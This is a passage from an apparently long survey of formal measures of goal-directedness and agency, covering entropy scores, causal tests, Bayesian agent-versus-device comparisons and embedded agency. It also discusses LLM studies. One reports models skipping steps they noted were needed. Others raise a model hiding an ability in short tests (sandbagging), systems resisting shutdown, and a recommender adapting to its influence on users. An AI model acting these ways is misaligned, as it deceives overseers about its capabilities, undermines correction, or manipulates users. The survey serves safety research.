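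$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

A model that gave the mouse a 90 percent chance of success would score only 0.21 bits. A model of a perfect mouse would score negative infinity, because it gives probability zero to failure, and the real mouse fails a fifth of the time.

| Chance of heading for the cheese | Best $\beta$ | Score in bits |
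|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-\infty$ | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 1 | $\infty$ | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese as high a score as one that reliably finds it. They defend this because neither result is likely to be an accident, but they also suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

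The measure provably meets three desiderata. Multiplying the utilities by a nonzero number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. The score is 0 for random behavior and reaches its maximum, the sum of $\log_2 n$ over all decisions, if the system follows the only optimal policy. It is also 0 if the system's decisions have no causal influence on the utility. The first property holds because the measure uses a family of models with different values of $\beta$. If the analyst fixed $\beta$ at 1, the perfect mouse would score 0.82 bits, and doubling the utilities would raise that to 0.97.

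The score adds up over decisions, so a mouse that goes for the cheese with probability 0.8 in each of ten separate trials gets 2.8 bits, more than a perfect mouse gets in a single trial. This makes sense if the score measures how much evidence the behavior provides that the mouse isn't acting at random, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. Dividing by the maximum possible score would probably be a better way to measure the degree of goal-directedness.

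This formula is not the only one that meets the three desiderata. Suppose a mouse can choose between three squares: one has cheese (worth 1), one is empty (0) and one has a trap (−9). One mouse chooses the cheese 90 percent of the time and otherwise the empty square. Another also chooses the cheese 90 percent of the time, but divides its mistakes equally between the empty square and the trap. The first scores 1.12 bits and the second 0.51, because the family assumes that serious mistakes are rare. We could instead use a family in which the mouse makes the best choice except for some fraction of the time, when it chooses at random. Laurent Orseau and colleagues used this kind of noise in an earlier proposal. The second mouse then scores 1.02 bits. If we also allow for mice that favor the worst choice, the new formula meets all three desiderata for single decisions. The only reason to prefer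 the original is the argument for assuming as little as possible, which is weak if we know that a system makes its mistakes at random.

### Algorithms and experiments

For a known utility function, the algorithm starts with some $\beta$ and compares the expected utility of the real behavior with that of the model's behavior. It raises $\beta$ if the real mouse does better than the model and lowers $\beta$ if the mouse does worse. The 80 percent mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, so the search stops when the model's expected utility is also 0.6. There is only one peak, so the search can't stop at the wrong one.

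Analysts often don't know which utility function to propose. They can then take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that a neural network of a certain size can express. The search for that score may stop at a local maximum, so the result is only a lower bound.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. They first tested policies that act at random some fraction of the time. As that fraction rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the score for the grid's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, and the score for an unknown utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09, both in natural-logarithm units. Even the most competent of these policies scored very low on the grid's own reward, probably because random steps near a cliff are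 mistakes that lose a lot of reward, which the formula assumes to be rare.

They then enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say the middle column drops because an easier goal gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit, although the last figure rises again. The right-hand column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the real reward does. In the first row, the unknown utility scores lower than the known one. This couldn't happen with a true maximum over a class that contains the real reward, so evidently either the search didn't find the maximum or the network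 couldn't represent the reward well enough.

One of the theorems would be useful to an auditor. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variables, it is at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the outcome. A system with a goal for next week must therefore also be goal-directed toward the variables through which it pursues that goal tomorrow. The result depends on the definition, as the third test requires, because the proof compares the families of models for the two sets of variables.

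### Triviality comes back

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class of utility functions is rich enough, any system that doesn't act at random is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes, for example, would be pointless. They therefore consider only utility functions of variables other than actions, such as the positions an agent passes through.

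Leaving actions out of the utility function is not quite sufficient, because positions can reveal them. Suppose a mouse in a long corridor goes one step left, one step back to the middle, and one step right. A utility function that gives 1 to this exact sequence of positions and 0 to all others predicts every step, so the mouse scores 3 bits out of a possible 3. This is the same problem as with the twitching creature. The score falls if each square has a fixed value and the mouse's utility is the sum over the squares it visits. No such function makes this route the only best one. If the right-hand square is worth more than the left-hand one, the mouse should have gone right first, and if it isn't, the mouse had no reason to prefer it at the end. The best explanation is then that the mouse likes being in the middle, which predicts only its second step and gives a score of 1 bit. The utility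 functions in the CliffWorld experiments have this additive form. In practice, much of the protection against triviality comes from that form rather than from leaving out the actions.

The clockwork mouse from the first section, wound up to run right whatever happens, scores 0 toward the cheese but a full bit toward *being on the right*. This seems to be a false positive. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the mouse because it wouldn't change course if its actions had different effects. MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining the two approaches by scoring a system under interventions. Suppose half the time we put the mouse on a treadmill that carries it the opposite way. The clockwork mouse would then end up on the right only half the time and score 0, whereas a mouse that wanted to be on the right and could see the treadmill would turn round and still score a full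 bit.

### The cheese-craving stone and other cases

Rajcic and Søgaard quote the informal version of the definition, which leaves out the comparison with guessing, and offer several cases as counterexamples.

In the simplest case, the maze contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it, and they conclude that any agent is goal-directed toward anything it can't influence. This is a fair complaint about the informal version, but the formula gives 0 because it subtracts what guessing would achieve. They concede this in a footnote, but add that 0 is also the maximum in this maze, so all behaviors are "equally goal-directed". That is true only in the sense that a score of 0 means none of them is goal-directed.

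The case is much harder to answer if the mouse doesn't know that there is no cheese and searches every corner of the maze for it. Most people would say that it is pursuing cheese. The formula still gives 0 toward getting cheese, because it uses the real effects of the mouse's actions, not the effects the mouse expects. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness, and this mouse is a clear example.

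The next case replaces the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so doing nothing is the best it can do. But it has only one option, and $\log_2 1 = 0$, so it scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about causal influence may already cover this case.

They think a black hole is more of a problem, since the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The theorem may not apply here, because someone could draw an arrow from the mouse's choice to its fate. The definition still gives 0, because every behavior attains the same expected utility and the most random of them is a coin toss. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the answer depends on how we set up the model. If we treat falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit toward falling in from the left. This is the same problem as with the clockwork mouse,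 and it isn't specific to black holes.

Their objection about finer-grained goals is better. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or merely not to be hungry. If a maze contains only cheddar, "cheddar" and "any cheese" get the same score. The analyst can separate them by putting cheddar on one side and brie on the other. If the mouse goes to the cheddar every time, "cheddar" scores 1 bit and "any cheese" scores 0. So the formula can distinguish two goals when the experiment does, and no behavioral measure could do more. But when the analyst takes the maximum over a class of utility functions, adding finer goals to the class can raise the score and never lowers it, as the enlarged goals in CliffWorld show. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative, but their formula does not include a penalty.

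In the last case, two mice each see what the other decides and take it into account. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal graph then contains a loop, and that finding strategies that are best responses to each other takes time exponential in the number of decisions. The loop arises because their example has the mice decide simultaneously and also observe each other's decisions. If each mouse sees only the other's previous move, the loop disappears. The formula also doesn't require solving the game. An analyst can hold one mouse's behavior fixed, treat it as part of the environment, and score the other.

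The formula can give wrong results when other agents do matter, though for a different reason. Suppose a mouse has to run into one of two holes while a cat chooses which to guard. The mouse's best strategy is to choose at random. If the cat does the same, nothing the mouse does changes its chances of escaping, and the formula gives the mouse a score of 0, as if it didn't care about the cat. This is a false negative, and it affects any agent that has a good reason to randomize.

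Late in their paper, Rajcic and Søgaard soften their claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and say they are open to treating the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. Two people who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the model of noise will get the same number, so the measure is objective in that sense. Mutual information is objective in the same sense, since it also depends on which signals the engineer includes. A stronger sense of "objective" would require a system to have a single degree of goal-directedness, whatever the analyst chose to include. The clockwork mouse is enough to show that this formula doesn't meet that requirement, but difficulties with existing formulas can't settle whether any formula could.

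### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. In the simplest version of their definition, a policy $\pi$ has goal-directedness

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{solve for a random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{choose a policy at random})}.$$

A robot in a house with two rooms, A and B, can stay where it is or change rooms at each step, so it has four possible policies. If the reward depends only on the room, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. With a random reward, the best policy is therefore "end up in A" half the time and "end up in B" half the time. A random choice of policy picks each of these a quarter of the time, so both score 2. "Always stay" and "always change rooms" score 0, which seems right.

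Maximum entropy goal-directedness handles "always stay" less well than Xu and Rivera's ratio does. If the robot starts in room A, it scores a full bit per move toward being in A, because its behavior in B is never observed. Xu and Rivera's ratio depends on the whole policy, including choices the robot never has to make. But it also depends on what the goals may refer to. Xu and Rivera allow rewards for moves as well as for states, which makes "always stay" optimal for some rewards, so it no longer scores 0.

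To avoid listing every reward function, they train a classifier to guess how a given policy was produced. If both ways of producing a policy are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 2/3 that the policy came from a random reward, the ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/3, which is 2 again. They also use *sparse* rewards, where only a few states count, because an agent needs more foresight to collect them.

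In 10,000 small random environments, the classifier's most useful feature was how often a policy stays put forever. Goal-directed policies did so less often and kept more options open. In a simulated taxi game, the classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then changed 70 to 80 actions in some good taxi policies so that the policies got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the altered policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera report this as evidence against the method, although they also question the notion of coherence behind the test.

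They applied the same idea to Meta's language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word) and others feedback on one random token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations learned to tell the two groups apart, and it still worked on copies fine-tuned on different problems. But the classifier only detects how the developers distributed the training feedback. Nobody has an intuitive example in which a model that learned from one token per answer is more goal-directed than one that learned from all of them. The definition is about sparse reward functions, whereas the experiment tests sparse feedback and involves no reward functions.

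In a different internal test, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and used another classifier to try to identify the task from the raw weights. It did no better than chance, and they infer that networks do not encode goals directly. But the classifier may have failed because of how the weights were presented. Swapping two units inside a network changes the list of weights without changing what the network does, so the task is hard to identify from weights read in a fixed order, even if the information is there. Sorting points into two groups is also an odd example of having a goal. Xu and Rivera's classifiers read activations, so the failure with raw weights is weak evidence against them.

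### Whether language models use the abilities they have

The measures so far give low scores to systems that are merely incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness instead as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

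Suppose two mice each reach the cheese 80 percent of the time. The first always follows its nose, which is wrong 20 percent of the time. The second has a perfect nose but carelessly fails to follow it 20 percent of the time. With utilities of +1 and −1, both have an expected utility of 0.6. The first couldn't do better, so its GD is 0.6/0.6 = 1, while the second could have reached 1, so its GD is 0.6. An observer who records only where the cheese was gives both mice 0.28 bits of maximum entropy goal-directedness. If the observer also records what each mouse smelled, the first gets a full bit, so part of the difference between the two measures comes from what the observer knows.

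Everitt and colleagues had language models build towers from simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, which averaging ten measurements reduces to about 0.25 cm. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues then simulated the tower task by adding the errors from this test to the true heights and picking the two blocks that looked tallest. They used the resulting towers to estimate what the model could have achieved. If random towers averaged 15 cm, these simulated ones 18 cm and the model's own 17 cm, the score would be 2/3.

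Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building the towers despite random disturbances, and combining all of these steps. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per setting. Most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Models did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but encouragement wasn't enough to make them use their abilities fully. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these results don't describe current systems.

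The scores differ from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers in isolation, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. They therefore got lower scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and on a test of whether they rebuilt a tower that fell, which suggests the measure captures something stable.

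The measure's weak point is its estimate of ability. A model that falls equally short of its ability in the short tests and the long task scores a perfect 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, and argue that otherwise the scores would not have dropped. That supports the assumption for models that scored low, but a high score remains ambiguous. A model that hid an ability in the short tests but used it in the long task could even score above 1. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. If a model takes too few measurements because its training rewarded short answers, GD counts that as a lack of goal-directedness, though the model may be pursuing another goal.

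### Judging actions by the agent's own map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) comes closer to handling the example of the mouse that searches an empty maze, because it tries to judge an agent's moves by what the agent believes. In the study, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square in text-based mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 percent on 7 by 7 grids to 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference.

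The agent was less reliable when the maze contained an object that looked like a goal but wasn't one. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and got through. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. A measure based only on the goal in the prompt would count these detours simply as errors.

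They then trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the agent's internal activations. It identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were suboptimal in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one, and they attribute many failures to the agent's imprecise picture of the maze rather than to a lack of goal-directedness. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal. Also, 82.5 percent of all moves were optimal in the reconstructed maze, against about 87 percent in the real one, so the real maze still predicts the agent's moves better than the agent's supposed beliefs do.

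Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps explained more of the agent's moves than the real maze did. But a looser hypothesis will fit more behavior whether or not it is true, as with the finer-grained goals. Intervening on the activations would be a better check. In their first attempts, changing a single layer at the positions they had used for the reconstruction did not affect the agent's moves. Only changing all layers at once did, so it remains unclear whether the agent uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

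## Definitions of agency

The measures of goal-directedness all score a system that the analyst has already picked out, such as a mouse or a language model. We need a different kind of definition to find out which parts of the world are agents and where each one ends. For example, we could explain a company's prices by the aims of the whole company, of one manager, or of a pricing program that the manager installed.

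### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define agents by whether they would adapt to a change in what their actions do, and they test for this with a causal model that has two kinds of variable. Ordinary variables describe a single occasion. For the mouse on the ice, they are its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each ordinary variable also has a *mechanism*, the rule that produces it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, for the position it is the slipperiness of the ice, and for getting the cheese it is the odds of finding it on each square. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes an ordinary variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. We change a mechanism if we alter the ice for good and give the mouse many trials to learn about it.

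We then check which mechanisms the policy responds to. We already know that the mouse changes direction when the odds of finding cheese change. It also changes direction if we make the ice so slippery that the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side opposite the one it chose, since going left is then the better choice.

To separate the mouse's goal from its means, we cut links in the model. If we hand out cheese by coin toss wherever the mouse is, it no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means. Kenton and colleagues call a variable $D$ a decision, and $U$ the goal of that decision, if two conditions hold:

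1. The mechanism of $D$ responds to the mechanism of $U$ even when $U$ no longer affects anything else.
2. This response disappears when $D$ no longer affects anything else.

The second condition excludes pointless changes. Suppose a sensor's calibration drifts whenever a nearby boiler runs hot. The sensor's mechanism responds to the boiler's, but it would still respond if nobody used the readings, so the sensor is not an agent.

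The rock in the pipe isn't an agent either. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so it fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, so would the rock together with a plumber who chose it to fit.

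The same reasoning leads to Kenton and colleagues' verdict that, for a frozen network, the agent is the process that trained it. The verdict is less clear for a network that can read. Suppose a network learned, in many different mazes, to read a note about where the cheese is and what its moves do, and then to make the best move. If the modeler includes the note as a variable, the network's policy is always "do what is best according to the note". If the modeler leaves the note out, the network's choices adapt and it can pass the test. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because it's easy to tell people how the consequences of their actions have changed, and it is now easy to tell language models this too.

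### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their algorithm finds exactly the right agents and goals. One assumption is that every agent responds optimally to every change, and another is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way the two conditions describe. In the proof, only the second of these prevents the algorithm from mistaking something else for a decision, so the theorem is not evidence that the definition matches the concept of agency.

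By this test, the ball in a valley is an agent that wants to be low, which most people would call a false positive. One variable is the place where the ball comes to rest and the other is its height there, so the shape of the ground is the mechanism of the height. One condition holds because the ball comes to rest at the new low point if we reshape the ground. The other holds because, if the ground is flat and the place makes no difference to the height, raising or lowering all of the ground doesn't change where the ball rests.

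The algorithm can also miss agents. Suppose a woman repays her debts only because lenders wouldn't otherwise lend to people like her. She benefits only from the loan, which came before the repayment. Her policy of repaying serves her own ends, but the act of repaying has no effect on them, so the algorithm treats it as a chance event. The algorithm also merges a human and a robot assistant who share a goal into one agent. Kenton and colleagues report both kinds of failure, though not the debt example, and trace them to another of their assumptions.

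Even so, the method can expose mistakes in a safety argument. According to an earlier analysis, a system that recommends content has no incentive to change its users' opinions if developers reward it for *predicted* clicks, using a model of each user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the predictions come from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the original diagram did not show.

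### Comparing two kinds of model

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. An observer sets up some *device* models, which map inputs to outputs, and some *agent* models, which pursue a goal with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

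where $M_g$ is the probability that the agent models, averaged together, give to what the system did, and $M_d$ is the same for the device models.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left five times and on the right five times, and always goes to it. A device model has to learn separately what the mouse does in each of the two situations. If every degree of reliability is equally likely beforehand, five identical responses have probability 1/6, so $M_d = 1/36$. An agent model with the goal of getting cheese has only one reliability to learn, and $M_g = 1/11$. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore 0.77. For a clockwork mouse that goes right all ten times, $M_d$ is the same but $M_g$ is only 1/2,772, so the probability that it is an agent is 0.01. If the observer adds "be on the right" as a second, equally likely goal, this probability rises to 0.62.

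Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Their devices react only to the last move and what is directly in front of them, and each of their agents has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The middle columns of the table give minus the natural logarithm of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behavior | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
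|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | about 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | above 0.999 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then switched to another. Modeling it as an agent with a fixed goal predicted this worse than modeling it as a device (92.1 against 64.5), but modeling it as an agent that occasionally switches goals predicted it much better (30.3). So whether the triangle is judged to be an agent can depend on whether the observer considered agents that switch goals.

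Kenton and colleagues object that this approach can mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. Whether it does so depends on what the observer counts as the rock's output. If the rock has only one possible output, device models predict it with certainty, and the probability that the rock is an agent can't exceed 1/2. But if the observer treats the rock's size as an output with 1,000 possible values, and the only candidate goal is to block the pipe, then $M_d = 1/1{,}000$ and $M_g = 1/2$, which gives a probability of 0.998 that the rock is an agent.

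They also object that a system with very few possible behaviors leaves nothing to compress. This is true of a single choice between two sides, to which both kinds of model give probability 1/2. Over repeated trials, the agent models slowly gain an advantage, reaching 0.96 for the cheese-seeking mouse after 100 trials. That advantage would level off if the device models included the short rule "go where the cheese is". Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because the rule "heat when it's cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

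### Performance across environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence rather than agency, but their formula suggests another way of grading agents, by how well they do in many environments. The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$ whose rewards never total more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If a simple guessing game takes 5 bits and chess takes 25, reward in the guessing game counts about a million times as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, therefore scores lower than a crude learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward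 after each observation.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

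The formula has more basic problems as a definition of agency. A program that acts at random gets a positive score, because some environments give reward whatever it does, so someone would have to choose a threshold for counting as an agent. The formula also requires the agent's boundary to be specified in advance, so it can't be used to find the agents in a company.

The measure has one clear later use. Because nobody can compute $K$ exactly, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to turn the definition into a practical test by approximating it, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Approximating a different formula would give a different test. The theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but it is not a later use, because Hutter defined it first and the measure is derived from that work.

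### A table that copies an agent

Suppose someone works out what an agent would do after every possible sequence of observations and stores the answers in a lookup table. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps needs about $10^{20}$ entries, so such a table isn't a practical concern, but it is still a test for definitions of agency.

Orseau and colleagues' formula gives the table the same probability of being an agent as the original, because it depends only on inputs and outputs. They seem comfortable with this kind of result. One of AlphaGo's networks can play Go well without searching ahead, and they think "it wants to win" describes this network much more simply than a long list of its weights. Legg and Hutter explicitly place no limits on an agent's internal workings. Under their measure, a table that copies every step gets the same score as the original, and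 one that stops early loses only the rewards that would have come later.

Under the adaptation definition, whether the table counts as an agent depends on what it copies. If it records only the habits of a mouse that has finished learning, it does not count, because its entries stay the same when the ice changes. But a table of everything the mouse would do over its whole life, including while it learns, would behave exactly like the mouse. After the ice changed, it would make the same early mistakes and improve at the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues' interventions could not distinguish it from the mouse.

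A definition can exclude the complete copy only by referring to what happens inside the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) does this. It argues that a machine with a single level of inputs, states and outputs is not enough to model agency, because in a real agent the trigger for an act comes from a higher, coarser level of description. But a complete copy is exactly as worrying as the original to someone who wants to predict whether a system will resist shutdown.

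### Whether agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices that the system doesn't settle. They take four properties that earlier work treats as necessary for agency and argue that each depends on such a choice.

First, an agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal. This premise is hard to deny. One could reply that two boundaries pick out two systems, but Abel and colleagues don't rely on this property alone.

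Second, an agent is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't cause its own fall. Abel and colleagues point out that the result of Kenton and colleagues' test for this depends entirely on which variables are in the causal model, as it did for the network that reads a note.

Third, an agent has goals. As with the twitching creature, any behavior fits some goal, even the behavior of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. We need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary. But having several candidate principles doesn't by itself make the choice arbitrary, since someone who wants to predict a system has a good reason to prefer goals that help with prediction.

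Finally, an agent adapts. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent because it combines these properties. This is a good argument for stating one's frame, but it doesn't show that every verdict changes with the frame. If a system lacks one property in every frame, no choice about the others will make it an agent. For example, a rock with only one possible output isn't adaptive, whichever changes we count as adaptation, at least if we draw its boundary at its surface. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to future work.

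### Velocity and thermometers

Velocity depends on a frame too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a velocity of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Velocity is still a sound concept because physicists can define a frame exactly, convert a velocity from one frame to another, and identify quantities that are the same in every frame, such as the difference between two passengers' velocities. If a definition of agency let us do the same, its dependence on a frame would just be an extra parameter.

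Kenton and colleagues partly do this. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory turns it into a thermometer, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out only correctness makes it the goal. These labels are consistent because they follow a rule. When a decision is left out, the variables it directly affects become decisions, and when a goal is left out, its direct causes become goals.

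In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) add a more general way to compare frames. They count a coarse model as a valid abstraction of a detailed one if corresponding interventions in the two models always give the same distribution of outcomes. They also prove that some verdicts stay the same when the frame changes. If none of the mechanisms in a group responds to anything else, treating the group as a single variable can't make it an agent, except in a trivial sense. The theorem requires that every intervention in the coarse model correspond to one in the detailed model, and that the coarse model keep all the information available to the supposed agent.

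Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same method to a common design for learning programs, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues' test identifies two agents, an actor whose goal is high predictions and a critic whose goal is accurate ones. Neither has reward as its goal, although the program as a whole clearly pursues it. An analyst who modeled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the program has no incentive to influence the world. Kenton and colleagues suggested also describing the program as a single agent, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is a valid abstraction and that the single agent maximizes reward.

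This is the best evidence of real use for Kenton and colleagues' approach, because the proof needs a model with explicit mechanisms. However, the proof doesn't quite use their definition. Jørgensen and colleagues call something an agent if its policy is always a best response under some utility function. Every policy is a best response under a constant utility function, which would make everything an agent, so they define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose behavior also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The drifting sensor still counts as a non-trivial agent, because its behavior changes when the boiler changes. Kenton and colleagues' second condition excludes it.

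Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. When each country used median voting, the error was 0.14, against 1.25 for predicting that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 5.1, slightly worse than the 4.6 for predicting no change. They take this as a measure of how far each voting system turns a country into a collective agent. This interpretation would be more convincing if they had also tried a predictor that doesn't assume agents, like Orseau and colleagues' devices. Choosing a citizen at random also makes the outcome hard for any method to predict.

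Other work is related to the adaptation definition but does not depend on its details. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a verbal version of it as part of a broader notion of "functional agency". *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent which does well under a large range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The idea is similar, but the theorem assumes a limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best policy, and would still hold if Kenton and colleagues had defined agents differently.

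### Agents inside their environment

A frame with a fixed boundary leaves out the fact that every real agent is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this causes. Traditional models assume that the agent acts on its environment from outside, can model that environment in every detail, and never has to think about itself. An embedded agent needs a model of the world that fits inside the world. It also has to treat itself as a physical system whose parts could be modified and may work against each other.

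An agent whose memory is only part of its world has too few memory states to represent each state of the world separately. If the world has 10 bits of state and 3 of them are the agent's memory, the world has 1,024 possible states and the memory has 8, so each memory state has to represent 128 world states on average. AIXI avoids this problem only because it has unlimited computing power and sits outside its environment.

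In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent is a fixed function from histories to actions, which nothing in the environment can change. If a robot drops a brick on its own computer, the function keeps choosing actions. Modeling the environment as ignoring all actions after the brick falls partly fixes this, but the robot still wouldn't reason about itself as something made of the same materials as the brick. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations, and reports both positive and negative results.

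Other agents are a further problem for AIXI, which considers every computable environment but isn't itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI may therefore not be among those the first one considers. Any guarantee that assumes AIXI considers the true environment then doesn't apply.

Orseau and colleagues also take the boundary as given, since they assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs. Kenton and colleagues' test is more flexible because the modeler can try different variables, but it still requires interventions that change the world without directly changing the agent. Suppose we test whether a robot would adapt to weaker magnets by weakening every magnet in the building, including those in the robot's motors. If the robot then moves differently, it may have adapted or we may have damaged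 it. The second condition helps distinguish the two, because a change caused by damage would remain even if the robot's actions no longer affected anything. But if the robot is both damaged and adapting, the change in its behavior won't disappear completely, and the test could miss a real agent.

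## Definitions of corrigibility

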